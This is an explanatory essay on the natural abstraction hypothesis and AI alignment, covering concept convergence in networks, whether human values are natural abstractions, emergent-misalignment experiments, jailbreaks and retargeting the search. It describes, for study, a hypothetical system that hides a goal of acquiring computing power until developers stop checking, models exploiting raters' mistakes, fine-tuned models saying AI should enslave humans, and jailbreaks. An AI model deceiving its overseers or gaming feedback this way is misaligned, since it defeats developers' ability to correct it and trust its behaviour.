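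59 can't be split this way because it is prime, but a neuron can still respond to a range of answers that are close together on its circle. Another neuron, whose circle orders the numbers differently, responds to a different range. The correct answer gets the most total support from the neurons. McCracken and colleagues find this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler ones, and once they renumber the circles, the neurons look much the same.

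Whether the networks share an abstraction therefore depends on the level of description. They all give the same answers, and if McCracken and colleagues are right, they all narrow down the answer with overlapping ranges. But they may use different circles, and they combine the two inputs differently. A looser description fits more networks, and "adds correctly" fits every successful one. McCracken and colleagues keep their claim from being empty by deriving a testable prediction that the number of circles a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the limit. The networks they trained fit this well, but earlier work found that some one-layer networks use every possible circle, or 29 for a limit of 59.

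Translation, in the sense used in the theorems, works in only one direction between the two networks. Doubling the angle of the pizza network's average gives the clock network's angle, since both two and eight o'clock double to four. The clock's variable is therefore a function of the pizza's, except when the average is at the exact centre. Both variables give the sum, but at this stage the pizza's also depends on how far apart the two numbers are, because that affects the average's distance from the centre. The clock's variable omits this information, so the pizza's can't be calculated from it.

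A general method shared across networks helps someone read concepts from a new one, even if the details differ. They would know to look for circles and overlapping ranges, but would still have to find which circles the network uses. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that similar methods appear in other kinds of group arithmetic.

### The same picture from different networks

Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that draw the same picture but have very different internals. They propose that training a network to achieve a specific objective, usually by gradient descent (repeatedly adjusting the network's connections to reduce its errors), tends to produce a fractured and entangled representation. In a fractured representation, separate parts of the network hold pieces of what should be one concept. In an entangled one,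 things that should be independent affect each other.

A network that draws a face using a fractured representation might store the left and right eyes separately, with nothing that represents "eye". If the representation is also entangled, a change that widens one eye might bend the mouth. Neither problem would be visible in the finished picture. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem that two representations can be equivalent for every observation but respond differently when someone intervenes.

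Like the gear example, this suggests that systems can produce the same output without sharing the same concepts. It is much weaker evidence against convergence in general, because the proposed cause is a particular training method. Wentworth also expects convergence only when learners need fairly general abilities, and drawing one picture is an extremely narrow task. A network that never has to draw another face, or the same face with its eyes closed, gains little from a general concept of an eye.

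Developers train nearly all large AI systems by gradient descent, so a problem limited to that method would still matter for alignment. The problem would be much more serious if networks with limited capacity, trained on many varied faces, still stored each eye separately.

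## Whether human values are natural abstractions

An AI could share human concepts of trees, chess openings and molecules and still have no concept of what people want. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth seemed to apply the natural abstraction hypothesis to human values too. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for predictive power, including neural networks, would develop a simple embedding of human values.

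He later said that he had badly explained the distinction between values and their inputs, and that almost everyone he had spoken to about the essay had missed it. He was confident about the *inputs to values*, which are the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. The 70% was his estimate that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that these inputs are natural abstractions, and he later raised it to at least 85%. He is agnostic about whether values themselves, meaning the caring rather than its objects, are natural abstractions, mainly because values vary much more between cultures than ideas of what counts as a tree.

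Suppose two people disagree about a curfew. Both understand that it would make the streets safer and restrict everyone's freedom, but one of them gives more weight to safety. Their values differ even though they share the same concepts. An AI that had both concepts would still have to learn from people how to weigh them, but people could at least explain this in terms it already had. An AI without a concept of freedom couldn't give freedom any weight.

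People from different cultures can argue about freedom and understand each other, which is some evidence that they share the concept. But they also all have human brains, so this is weak evidence that an AI would share it.

### Values as something a predictor needs

The claim that human values are natural abstractions has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that other civilisations would form them independently, as any civilisation with wheels would probably form the concept of a circle. The weak version is that anyone trying to predict people would need them, as a visitor to a cricket match would soon need the rules to predict what the players will do next. Human values are almost certainly more like the rules of cricket. An alien species would have no reason to invent either, but a system that predicts people well may have to represent human values. The weaker claim may be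 enough for alignment, since AI systems operate in a world full of people.

The argument for it has three premises:

- Anyone who predicts people well has to model what they want.
- A compact variable for what people want takes far less capacity than a simulation of their brains.
- That variable is what people mean by their values.

An observer can predict that a thirsty hiker will walk to a stream by knowing that she wants water and believes the stream is there, without knowing anything about the roughly 86 billion neurons in her brain. One participant in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* argues on these grounds that an efficient model of anything closely tied to human behaviour should contain human values as fairly explicit variables.

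Wentworth's own version starts from the concept "human", which summarises the information about one person that is relevant to people far away. He expects this information to divide roughly into parts, one of which is values, just as a branching pattern is part of what "tree" summarises.

The theorems do not support that division. Let X₁ be a person's conduct at work and X₂ their conduct at home. The person's values explain part of the correlation between the two, but so do health, temperament, habits and beliefs. Someone who knew only the person's values could still learn about their conduct at home from their conduct at work, so values alone do not satisfy the mediation condition. A latent that satisfied it would have to include the other traits too. The gear's speed and temperature raised the same problem, because the theorems cover everything two parts share without separating it into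 concepts. Wentworth acknowledged in 2020 that he was most uncertain about how to treat properties of natural abstractions, such as a human's values.

Redundancy may hold only over a long record of someone's conduct. The psychologist Walter Mischel argued in 1968 that what people do in one situation rarely correlates above about 0.3 with what they do in another. As with the test scores, averages over many acts correlate much more strongly. If every pair of acts correlated at 0.3, the averages of two sets of 100 acts would correlate at 0.98. A system that had observed someone for years could therefore identify a stable trait that no single choice reveals.

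### Several variables that could count as values

A good predictor would probably form more than one variable that could count as "what this person values". Suppose a man says he wants to save for retirement, spends everything he earns, and will be ashamed at sixty that he didn't save. To predict his bank balance, a system needs to model the preferences he acts on, which economists call revealed preferences. Predicting what he tells his friends requires modeling the preferences he states, and predicting his shame requires some idea of what he would want after more experience and thought.

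One participant in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* thinks the idea of aligning an AI with human values is incoherent, and gives the gap between stated and revealed preferences as a key reason. Another replies that a capable predictor would model stated preferences too, because people use them to understand themselves, which affects what they do. The same person expects, with less confidence, that the predictor would also represent where someone's values are heading, much as an adult can partly foresee what a young cousin will come to care about. Knowing what people are trying to say about their values could help predict their failed attempts to say it, just as knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem helps a teacher predict students' mistakes.

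This is a good answer to the worry that inconsistent values are impossible to model. But it leaves several variables where the argument needs one. Each helps predict what the man who can't save will do, so predictive power gives no reason to treat his future shame, rather than his present spending, as showing what he really values.

Even a single kind of preference can fit the same behaviour in several ways, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018. Let R be a person's preferences and p their way of choosing actions, so that their behaviour is p(R). Now define a contrary way of choosing, p′, which for any preferences does what p would do with the opposite ones, so that p′(R) = p(−R). It follows that

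p′(−R) = p(R)

A woman who likes cake and chooses what she likes behaves exactly like one who hates cake and reliably chooses what she hates. The second description is hardly longer than the first, so a preference for simple explanations does not rule it out. The theorems about natural latents do not rule it out either, because a reward function R and its negative −R each determine the other, so if one is a natural latent, the other is too.

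It is hard to tell what people value from their behaviour alone. A smoker who keeps failing to quit may value smoking more than she admits, or she may value her health and lack self-control. Both explanations can predict that she smokes the same number of cigarettes. Choosing between them requires an assumption about how well people pursue what they value, and that assumption has to come from something other than their behaviour.

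A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* makes a similar point about a thermostat. Someone could describe it as wanting its sensor, the room, or the whole world to be at the set temperature. The commenter thinks people would be like the thermostat to a superintelligent AI, so working out what they want would be partly a matter of interpretation. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because people do far more than a thermostat and can object when someone misreads them. But they can't object to a reading that differs from theirs only in situations nobody has thought of.

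Many moralities are also consistent with the same facts about the world. Two people may agree about everything that happens on a pig farm and disagree about whether to eat pork. This is a strong reason to doubt that a learner could find one correct morality in its environment. It doesn't count against the weaker claim that a system could learn to predict people, because their moral views are themselves facts it can learn. Wentworth thinks niceness and cooperation are more likely than values as a whole to be natural abstractions, though perhaps only in an environment made up mainly of human minds.

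### Complicated origins and compact summaries

Evolution produced human values as a collection of rules of thumb that happened to help genes spread, so they seem unlikely to form a compact concept. Wentworth replies in *Alignment By Default* that a tree is also a pile of "organic spaghetti code", yet the concept "tree" still summarises what matters about it at a distance.

He is right that a complicated origin doesn't rule out a compact summary. But a summary is compact because it leaves things out, and with values the omissions could be important. Suppose a dislike of endless repetition decides only one in every 10,000 two-option choices. A model that treated those rare choices as coin tosses would lose one bit of accuracy every 10,000 choices. A learner with limited capacity would do better to drop the preference and use the capacity for something else. But if an AI arranged a future in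 which everyone lived the same pleasant day forever, that preference would matter more than most. A summary that helps to predict people in their present lives may therefore be a poor guide to what they would want in a very different world.

### Reflective concepts

Yudkowsky objects that human values are among the concepts an AI is least likely to share with humans. In his 2024 reply to Wentworth, he expects an AI's concepts to overlap with human ones most when they only describe nature, as "electron" does, and less when they concern what one can do with things. For example, the category "handle" is useful to a creature with hands, but less so to a system that acts mainly by sending messages. He expects the least overlap in *reflective concepts*, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. He argues that most people don't notice this dependence and treat the boundary as part of the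 world. He counts human values as heavily reflective, along with corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down.

If Yudkowsky is right, finding the concept "tree" in every neural network would reveal little about whether human values are natural abstractions. The argument for natural abstractions allows for this exception. According to Wentworth, different minds share concepts because the environment fixes them, so the argument doesn't guarantee that they will share a concept whose boundary depends on something else.

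Yudkowsky's main example is the concept "easy to understand". A person recognises a friend's face without effort but struggles to multiply two eight-digit numbers, while a pocket calculator multiplies them instantly but can't recognise faces. He suggests that an AI may have nothing corresponding to effort, and so no notion of easiness. It might instead classify problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them, or only by whether it can predict the answer. He allows that the concept may be general enough for an AI to have some equivalent.

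However, human minds are part of the AI's environment. A system that has to predict where students will give up on a textbook needs to know what students find easy. It can learn this from their exam results, without considering what it finds easy itself. One participant in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* expects that a person could use the same method to learn what an alien species finds easy. So a concept is reflective only relative to a particular mind. When a human applies "easy for a human to understand", the concept depends on their own mind, but for an AI it is an ordinary fact about the environment.

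Wentworth answered Yudkowsky about a year and a half later. He thinks an AI obviously would not use "easy to understand" internally the way people do. He also suggests, without much confidence, that the human concept may be natural for any mind that models humans. In that case people could use it for alignment, as long as they did not expect the AI to care about it. He now doubts that corrigibility is reflective at all. Yudkowsky identifies it by imagining an error-prone AI building a second AI and asking how the first would want the second to behave. Wentworth accepts that this is a very reflective way to pick out the behaviour, but thinks someone might describe the behaviour more directly.

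"Marriage" is an easier case. One list in the discussion includes it, along with "apple" and "gluon", among concepts that are not reflective. Another participant disagrees. After a civil divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest may say that a couple were never married, while their neighbours say that they were. The answer depends on how someone weighs church law, civil law and custom. But an AI could learn what each of these implies from public records and ordinary conversation, without access to human feelings. "Marriage" is therefore reflective only in how someone weighs the three. Like money, it is useful for prediction because people act on it.

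Pain is a much harder case. A participant who defends Yudkowsky's view points out that much of what people ultimately value consists of their own states, such as happiness or pain. By contrast, a robot that tries to minimise the amount of blue in the universe has a goal that refers to the robot only to the extent that it is blue.

A predictor can learn a great deal about pain from cries, limps and damaged nerves. Occasionally a surgical patient given a muscle relaxant wakes up during the operation, feels pain and cannot move. A concept of pain based only on behaviour at the time would miss this, but a better predictor would include it, because the patient may describe the pain afterwards. A lobster can never give such a report. People who wonder whether a lobster feels pain in boiling water want to know whether its state is like one they know from their own experience. Two systems could predict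 all of the lobster's movements equally well even if only one of them classified its state as pain.

This bears on Wentworth's 85%, because pain is one of the inputs to values. His usual examples of inputs are trees, cars and people, which anyone can observe from outside, so confidence about those shouldn't automatically extend to pain or happiness. Even "human" may not be a clear natural abstraction. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* considers a diamond, a regular arrangement of carbon atoms, a fairly clear one, but is much less sure about "human", because people already use the word differently and will disagree more once technology can produce new variations.

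Yudkowsky's argument implies that two people's reflective concepts should also differ somewhat, because human minds differ. One reader asks why this doesn't make people dangerously misaligned with each other. Another answers that human brains share nearly the same architecture, while an AI's is very different. That makes the problem a matter of degree, and neither side can measure how much difference is too much.

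### Extending a concept to new cases

People often have to decide how a familiar concept applies to something new. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, considers this a central part of philosophy and argues that advanced AI systems will have to do a lot of it. One of his examples is whether using pigs in medical experiments is acceptable. Someone considering this might propose a principle, compare it with their intuitions about particular cases, and revise either until the two fit.

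Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to do this, although people may still care that an AI does it their way. If the method is specific to humans, teaching it to an AI would be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching them mathematics. The disagreement could also extend beyond a few borderline objects. Like speakers who use "green" and "grue", an AI and a person could agree about every case so far and disagree about the next, and the environment might never show either to be wrong.

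He allows for some differences between an AI's concepts and human ones. An AI might have a slightly different concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", and extend it in slightly different ways, yet still be honest in every case that matters. Less is often at stake in borderline cases. Someone who values life need not care much whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation counts as alive. Recognising that killing everyone is bad doesn't require subtle philosophy. An AI that treats honesty as a limit on what it does is also less likely to run into strange cases than one that tries to be as honest as possible.

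Manipulation is the exception that worries Carlsmith most. People distinguish it from legitimate persuasion by thinking about salespeople, politicians and friends, none of whom can foresee the effect of every sentence. Suppose an AI can predict that a user will accept a proposal if it mentions the costs last and reject it if it mentions them first. Both versions are true and complete, but whichever the AI chooses, it knowingly determines the result. Everyday examples do not settle whether this counts as manipulation, and the people involved may be unable to tell what the AI is doing. Carlsmith considers the problem urgent because people will rely on such systems for safety research itself.

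He expects sufficiently advanced systems to be able to work out how people would extend a concept, and worries more about whether they would be inclined to follow the answer. This assumes there is an answer to work out. As he acknowledges, different people might extend the same concept differently even after long reflection, so an AI would also need to know whose judgement to predict.

### Whether language models have one variable for bad conduct

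In an earlier essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith points out that current AI systems must understand concepts such as "helpfulness" and "honesty" very early on. He thinks this makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives, though a system can understand honesty without being motivated by it. Experiments on *emergent misalignment* suggest that language models internally connect many kinds of good and bad conduct.

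Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and received code with a security flaw that the reply did not mention. They then asked the new model selected questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples explained that they needed insecure code for a class on security. The model must therefore have responded to the apparent intention behind the code rather than to the flaws alone.

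Training a model to write insecure code also changed its views on slavery, which should not have happened if the model stored a separate rule for every kind of misconduct. Yudkowsky, who had not expected the result, called it possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far, because it suggested that good things were becoming linked in one central preference.

Researchers later looked for this preference inside models. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared a fine-tuned model's internal activity during misaligned and aligned answers, and found a direction in that activity that separated the two. Removing the same direction from models fine-tuned on other kinds of harmful data also greatly reduced their misaligned answers. In a follow-up, the same group tried to train a model to give bad medical advice without becoming worse in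 general. They had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. Without it, the model learned general misconduct, which fitted the examples more efficiently.

These results support the premise that a model needs fewer resources for a compact variable than for a long list of separate rules. But the models in the comparison all started from the same base model and probably got the direction from it, so the similarity between them is not evidence that independent learners would find the same one. A direction that separates misconduct from decent behaviour is also much less than a set of values. For example, it does not determine how a decent person should weigh freedom against safety when voting on a curfew.

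There are also signs that the variable comes from human writing. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models to continue lists of numbers, using answers that often included numbers such as 666 and 911. These models gave misaligned answers too, at least when the test questions were formatted like the training examples. Human culture is the only link between 666 and enslaving people. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the numbers came from a language model instructed to be evil and may have contained other patterns.

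Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a more direct link in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and identified a feature that strongly controlled the misaligned behaviour. In ordinary text, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The model may have learned from stories and other writing that someone who does one kind of harm tends to do others, and then begun to imitate such a person.

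Even if language models learned the category of bad conduct from text about villains, it could still be a natural abstraction, because the people who wrote that text may have been describing a real pattern. Researchers could test this with agents that had learned to trade and cooperate in a simulated world without any human text. They would train the agents to cheat in one narrow way, such as giving short weight when selling grain, and check whether they also began to steal and break promises. If they did, bad conduct might be a natural category wherever agents have to deal with one another. If they cheated only on the grain, it would be more likely that language models had learned the category from us.

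## From a shared concept to an AI that acts on it

An AI system could have an accurate concept of what people value and still pursue something else, just as a con artist can understand honesty and still deceive people. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about which concepts AI systems learn, and several other conditions must hold before a system acts on one of them as people intend.

### From having a concept to relying on it

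People can rely on an AI's concept of something such as human values only if four conditions hold:

- *Presence*: the system's world model contains the concept in some form.
- *Simple embedding*: the concept is easy to read off from the system's activity.
- *Identification*: people can find the embedding and tell that it is the right one.
- *Robustness*: the concept still picks out the right things when the system searches hard for plans that satisfy it.

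Whether a model represents human values hardly depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Alignment By Default* argues that any model with enough general predictive power must represent them somewhere, since it has to predict the people who hold them. A narrower system could help design a fusion reactor without modelling anyone's values.

The hypothesis helps most with simple embedding, through the argument that learners with limited capacity have to summarise, although the theorems do not cover encoding. It also helps somewhat with identification, because people who share a concept can test a candidate on cases they already know how to classify. But Wentworth considers identification the main limiting factor. He doubts that values will correspond to a single neuron, and he is not confident that anyone who saw the embedding would recognise it. Nobody knows what kind of mathematical object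 to look for. It could be a score for every possible future, a ranking of a few options, or a procedure for revising one's aims.

Robustness gets the least support, because the translation theorem limits only the average error over ordinary observations, and a system that acts on a concept can create situations that would otherwise be very rare.

### Learning values from imperfect feedback

The second half of *Alignment By Default* describes a way to align a system without anyone identifying its embedding of human values. Developers first train the system to predict, and it forms a simple embedding of those values. They then train it on feedback about what people want. Such feedback is always a proxy, because raters sometimes approve wrong answers that look right to them. A system that learned to predict the raters perfectly would learn to exploit their mistakes.

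Wentworth suggests that poor data might prevent this. If the feedback is too noisy to reveal how the raters make their judgements, the system may get its best score by using the concept of values it already has. The data must be good enough to point to human values but too poor to reveal how people collected it, and he warns that it may not be possible to meet both conditions.

He gives no numbers for the window, but a simple model shows what its size depends on. Suppose a system adopts a rule once the rule saves more bits in describing the feedback than it takes to specify. For illustration, assume that selecting the existing concept of values takes 20 bits and modelling the raters, including their blind spots, takes 120. Assume also that the two rules disagree about one answer in 1,000, and that raters press the wrong button 10% of the time.

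Compared with guessing, the values rule saves about 0.53 bits per rating, so it makes up for the bits needed to specify it after about 38 ratings. On each disagreement, the rater rule saves an average of about 2.5 bits more than the values rule. It makes up for the extra bits needed to specify it after about 39 disagreements, which takes about 39,000 ratings. Between 38 and 39,000 ratings, the system does best by using its concept of values.

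More noise mostly moves this window. If raters press the wrong button 40% of the time, it runs from about 690 ratings to 855,000, so its upper end is still roughly 1,000 times its lower end. Whether the system already has a concept of what raters approve of matters much more. If selecting that concept takes only 25 bits, the window ends after about 2,000 ratings, even at the original error rate. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about human biases and about how developers train AI, so they may well have this concept already.

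Wentworth expects most training objectives to be so far from human values that even a little data reveals the difference. He hopes developers will try many objectives and keep the systems that seem to do what people want. But this repeats the problem, because developers end up selecting systems that look good to them. He considers deception the most likely failure, though the system need not intend it. Westover, Khandelwal and others give a similar warning on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. If developers select too hard on a fixed set of alignment tests, models may drift in ways that the tests don't detect.

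Wentworth put the chance that this stage works at 10–20%, assuming that a simple embedding of values exists. He gave that assumption a 70% chance, which makes the combined chance 7–14%, and he put the whole path at about 10%. He roughly halved the figure for the long term, because people would have to trust the resulting system to align its successors without being sure that it was aligned itself. But if the path did work, the system would pursue a basically correct model of human values, so it would be a safer designer of successors than a system that only tried to look aligned, which might build one even better at deceiving people.

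These are one person's guesses from 2020, before chatbots trained on human ratings came into wide use. Experiments on emergent misalignment have since given some support to the mechanism, because training on insecure code apparently worked through a broad concept of bad conduct that the model already had. The researchers had not intended that broader change, though.

### Whether training can aim a system at a chosen concept

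Yudkowsky has a separate doubt that would remain even if AI systems shared all our concepts. In his reply to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he questions whether machine learning can robustly point an AI in any direction its builders choose, even if a reasonably short translation of that direction into the AI's concepts exists during training. He guesses that this doubt explains more of his disagreement with Wentworth than alien concepts do.

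Wentworth replied that they probably don't disagree about it, since he doesn't expect ordinary training to aim a system robustly either, and his hopes depend on other methods. Both men could therefore still doubt ordinary training even if the natural abstraction hypothesis were entirely true.

Other researchers think alignment should be fairly easy, because current language models already show good moral reasoning and human values are everywhere in the training data. In February 2026, Andreoletti argued against this view in *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. Andreoletti considers only requests that are obviously harmful. The rule against helping with them is simple, it appears often in human writing, and companies have strong reasons to enforce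 it. Models also seem to know that the requests are bad. Yet people keep finding unusual ways of asking that get models to help, so Andreoletti concludes that models have learned narrower rules that happen to produce refusals in training.

One reply is that jailbreaks are evidence of imperfect alignment, not of a complete lack of it. Another is that a language model can produce many characters, and some jailbreaks replace the helpful assistant with a different one. The assistant could then be aligned even though the model sometimes stops producing it. Andreoletti accepts that it makes more sense to describe characters as aligned than the whole model, but answers that people need the whole model to be safe. Developers would have to align one character and also ensure that the model keeps producing it, even when users try to replace it. Andreoletti regards jailbreaks as strong evidence that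 developers have not done the latter, and as weaker evidence that the assistant itself is not robustly aligned.

Some jailbreaks also work by deception. If a user invents circumstances in which helping would be right, a model that believes the story may be gullible without having bad values. *Stop posting prompt injections on Twitter* calls such tricks misuse and notes that con artists also get people to act against their values. This is a good defence of a model that was deceived, but not of one that recognises a request as harmful and complies because the wording is unfamiliar.

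Jailbreaks show that years of training have not made the concept of harm reliably control models' behaviour. They are not evidence that models lack the concept, and Andreoletti's argument assumes that models have it. Jailbreaks therefore count against the optimists much more than against Wentworth, who gave alignment by default only about a 10% chance.

### A good concept can also serve a deceptive system

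The hypothesis offers some protection against a training failure in which a system adopts a rough approximation of the goal its developers had in mind. If the goal is a natural abstraction, a capable system should already have an accurate concept of it, and so is less likely to adopt an approximation.

A system can have an accurate concept of a goal without having that goal. Suppose a system has the goal of getting as much computing power as possible and expects its developers to retrain it if they find out. If it has an accurate concept of what they want, it can behave perfectly until they stop checking. If its concept were vague, it would make mistakes that might reveal its actual goal. An accurate concept therefore makes an honest system more reliable and a deceptive one harder to catch, and the two may behave identically throughout training.

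Alien concepts would not make deception less likely. Wentworth expects that if natural abstraction failed, capable systems would realise that their goals must eventually diverge from human ones, and so have a reason to hide their intentions. The hypothesis is about how well a system understands the training goal, but whether the system adopts that goal depends on the training.

### Retargeting the search

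In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposes setting a system's goal directly instead of hoping that feedback will produce the right one. A route planner shows the idea. It can find a way to any town on its map, and someone who wants a different destination changes only the destination. If an AI plans in a similar way, developers could in principle do the following:

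1. Find the system's internal concept of a suitable target, such as what its user intends.
2. Find the internal process that searches for plans.
3. Make the concept the target of that process.

He calls this *retargeting the search*. It assumes that the system has a usable concept of the target and a general-purpose search process that can accept any target. The natural abstraction hypothesis supports only the first assumption.

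Wentworth expects developers would usually have to build the target from several of the AI's concepts. Shared concepts would keep the description short. If a system had no concept of a human, developers might try "featherless biped", find that a plucked chicken qualifies, and then have to keep adding exceptions. He guesses that "what the user intends" will be easier to express than "human values". He also thinks developers would probably have to retarget the system repeatedly during training, so that it does not become misaligned before they start.

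The method would remove the risk that training gives the system the wrong goal, because developers would set the goal themselves, though they would still have to choose a good one. The method would also remove a deceptive system's hidden goal, unless the system had learned to hide it from the tools used to find it.

Critics have mostly attacked the assumption about search. In the discussion of *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one argues that a model limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It may compare only ten, in which case whatever proposed those ten has already done most of the narrowing. Changing the search's target would not necessarily change which plans are proposed.

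Wentworth replies that a system can generate shortcuts to suit whatever goal it has. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful guide wherever the exit is. He also describes a colleague whose tasks have included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The colleague can evidently plan for very different goals. Wentworth would change only the system's overall goal and let it set its own subgoals. The critic accepts that a system could work this way, but still expects real systems to be more closely tuned to the tasks they were trained on.

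Another critic points out that the shortcuts in Stockfish, the chess program, help only with winning. If someone retargeted it to have as many pawns as possible, its tables of solved endgames would be useless. An AI retargeted to human values might likewise pursue them much less skilfully than the measurable goals it had practised. One participant answers that poor skill may be good enough unless the system has to compete with systems that haven't been retargeted. Wentworth adds that highly specialised systems do not pose most of the danger. But a general system can also be far better at some goals than others, so the critic's point partly applies to general systems too.

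There is little direct evidence about whether neural networks search in this way. *Searching for Search*, an essay from 2022, argues that researchers lack a clear definition of search and have very little idea which algorithms to expect networks to learn. More recently, *Where's the Plan?* examined how language models write rhyming couplets and found that only one of the models tested, Gemma-3-27B, depended causally on an internal encoding of the coming rhyme. Choosing a rhyme in advance is a very limited kind of planning, so this result provides almost no evidence about general-purpose search. A goal may also be spread over many steps of a system's work, with no explicit representation in any single pass through the network.

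Retargeting also needs much better tools than other uses of interpretability. A tool that only detects when a system is thinking about making a pathogen could warn people, but would not let them change the system's goal. Accordingly, in *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth wants to understand agency and abstraction well enough to make interpretability reliable, and only then look for a target and retarget the search. *The Plan* (2025) keeps this approach. *Convergence of abstractions* describes pointing an optimiser at an accurate representation of human values as a possible key stage of alignment, but "far from a sufficient plan" for safe superintelligence.

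### Small errors under strong optimisation

Suppose a system's concept of a good outcome is wrong about one plan in a million, and the system rates each of those bad plans above every good one. If it considers ten plans at random and picks the highest-rated one, its chance of picking one of those bad plans is about one in 100,000. If it considers ten million, the chance is about 99.995%. The concept is equally accurate in both cases, but the more capable search almost always picks a plan that the concept is wrong about.

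The result depends on the bad plans getting the highest ratings. If they were rated no higher than good plans, the chance of choosing one would stay at one in a million however many plans the system considered. But some errors are likely to push the ratings of bad plans above those of good ones. For example, smiling and happiness go together in ordinary life, so a concept that partly confuses them will seem accurate. A system that searches for the highest-rated plan may then find one that produces extreme amounts of smiling and no happiness.

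Wentworth accepts that retargeting is not robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He hopes for a target that fails gracefully, such as one that leaves people able to correct the system. If the hypothesis is true, the AI's concept should at least start closer to the human one, and developers should need less precision to specify it. How close the concept needs to be depends on how hard the system optimises.

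The meaning of a target may also become unclear as the system learns more. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) imagines an 18th-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls to decide whether to eat meat. Someone with modern concepts might take this as a question about whether animals can suffer or about their moral status, and the original question does not determine which. A concept inside an AI could be just as vague, since training makes it only as precise as the task requires. After retargeting, the system might behave well for a while and then have to choose between several more precise versions of its target.

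The essay suggests making the target part of the reward throughout, so that training rewards the system for refining the concept. Developers would then need a good specification of the target. If they used imperfect feedback instead, the system could again learn to satisfy the feedback rather than pursue the target.
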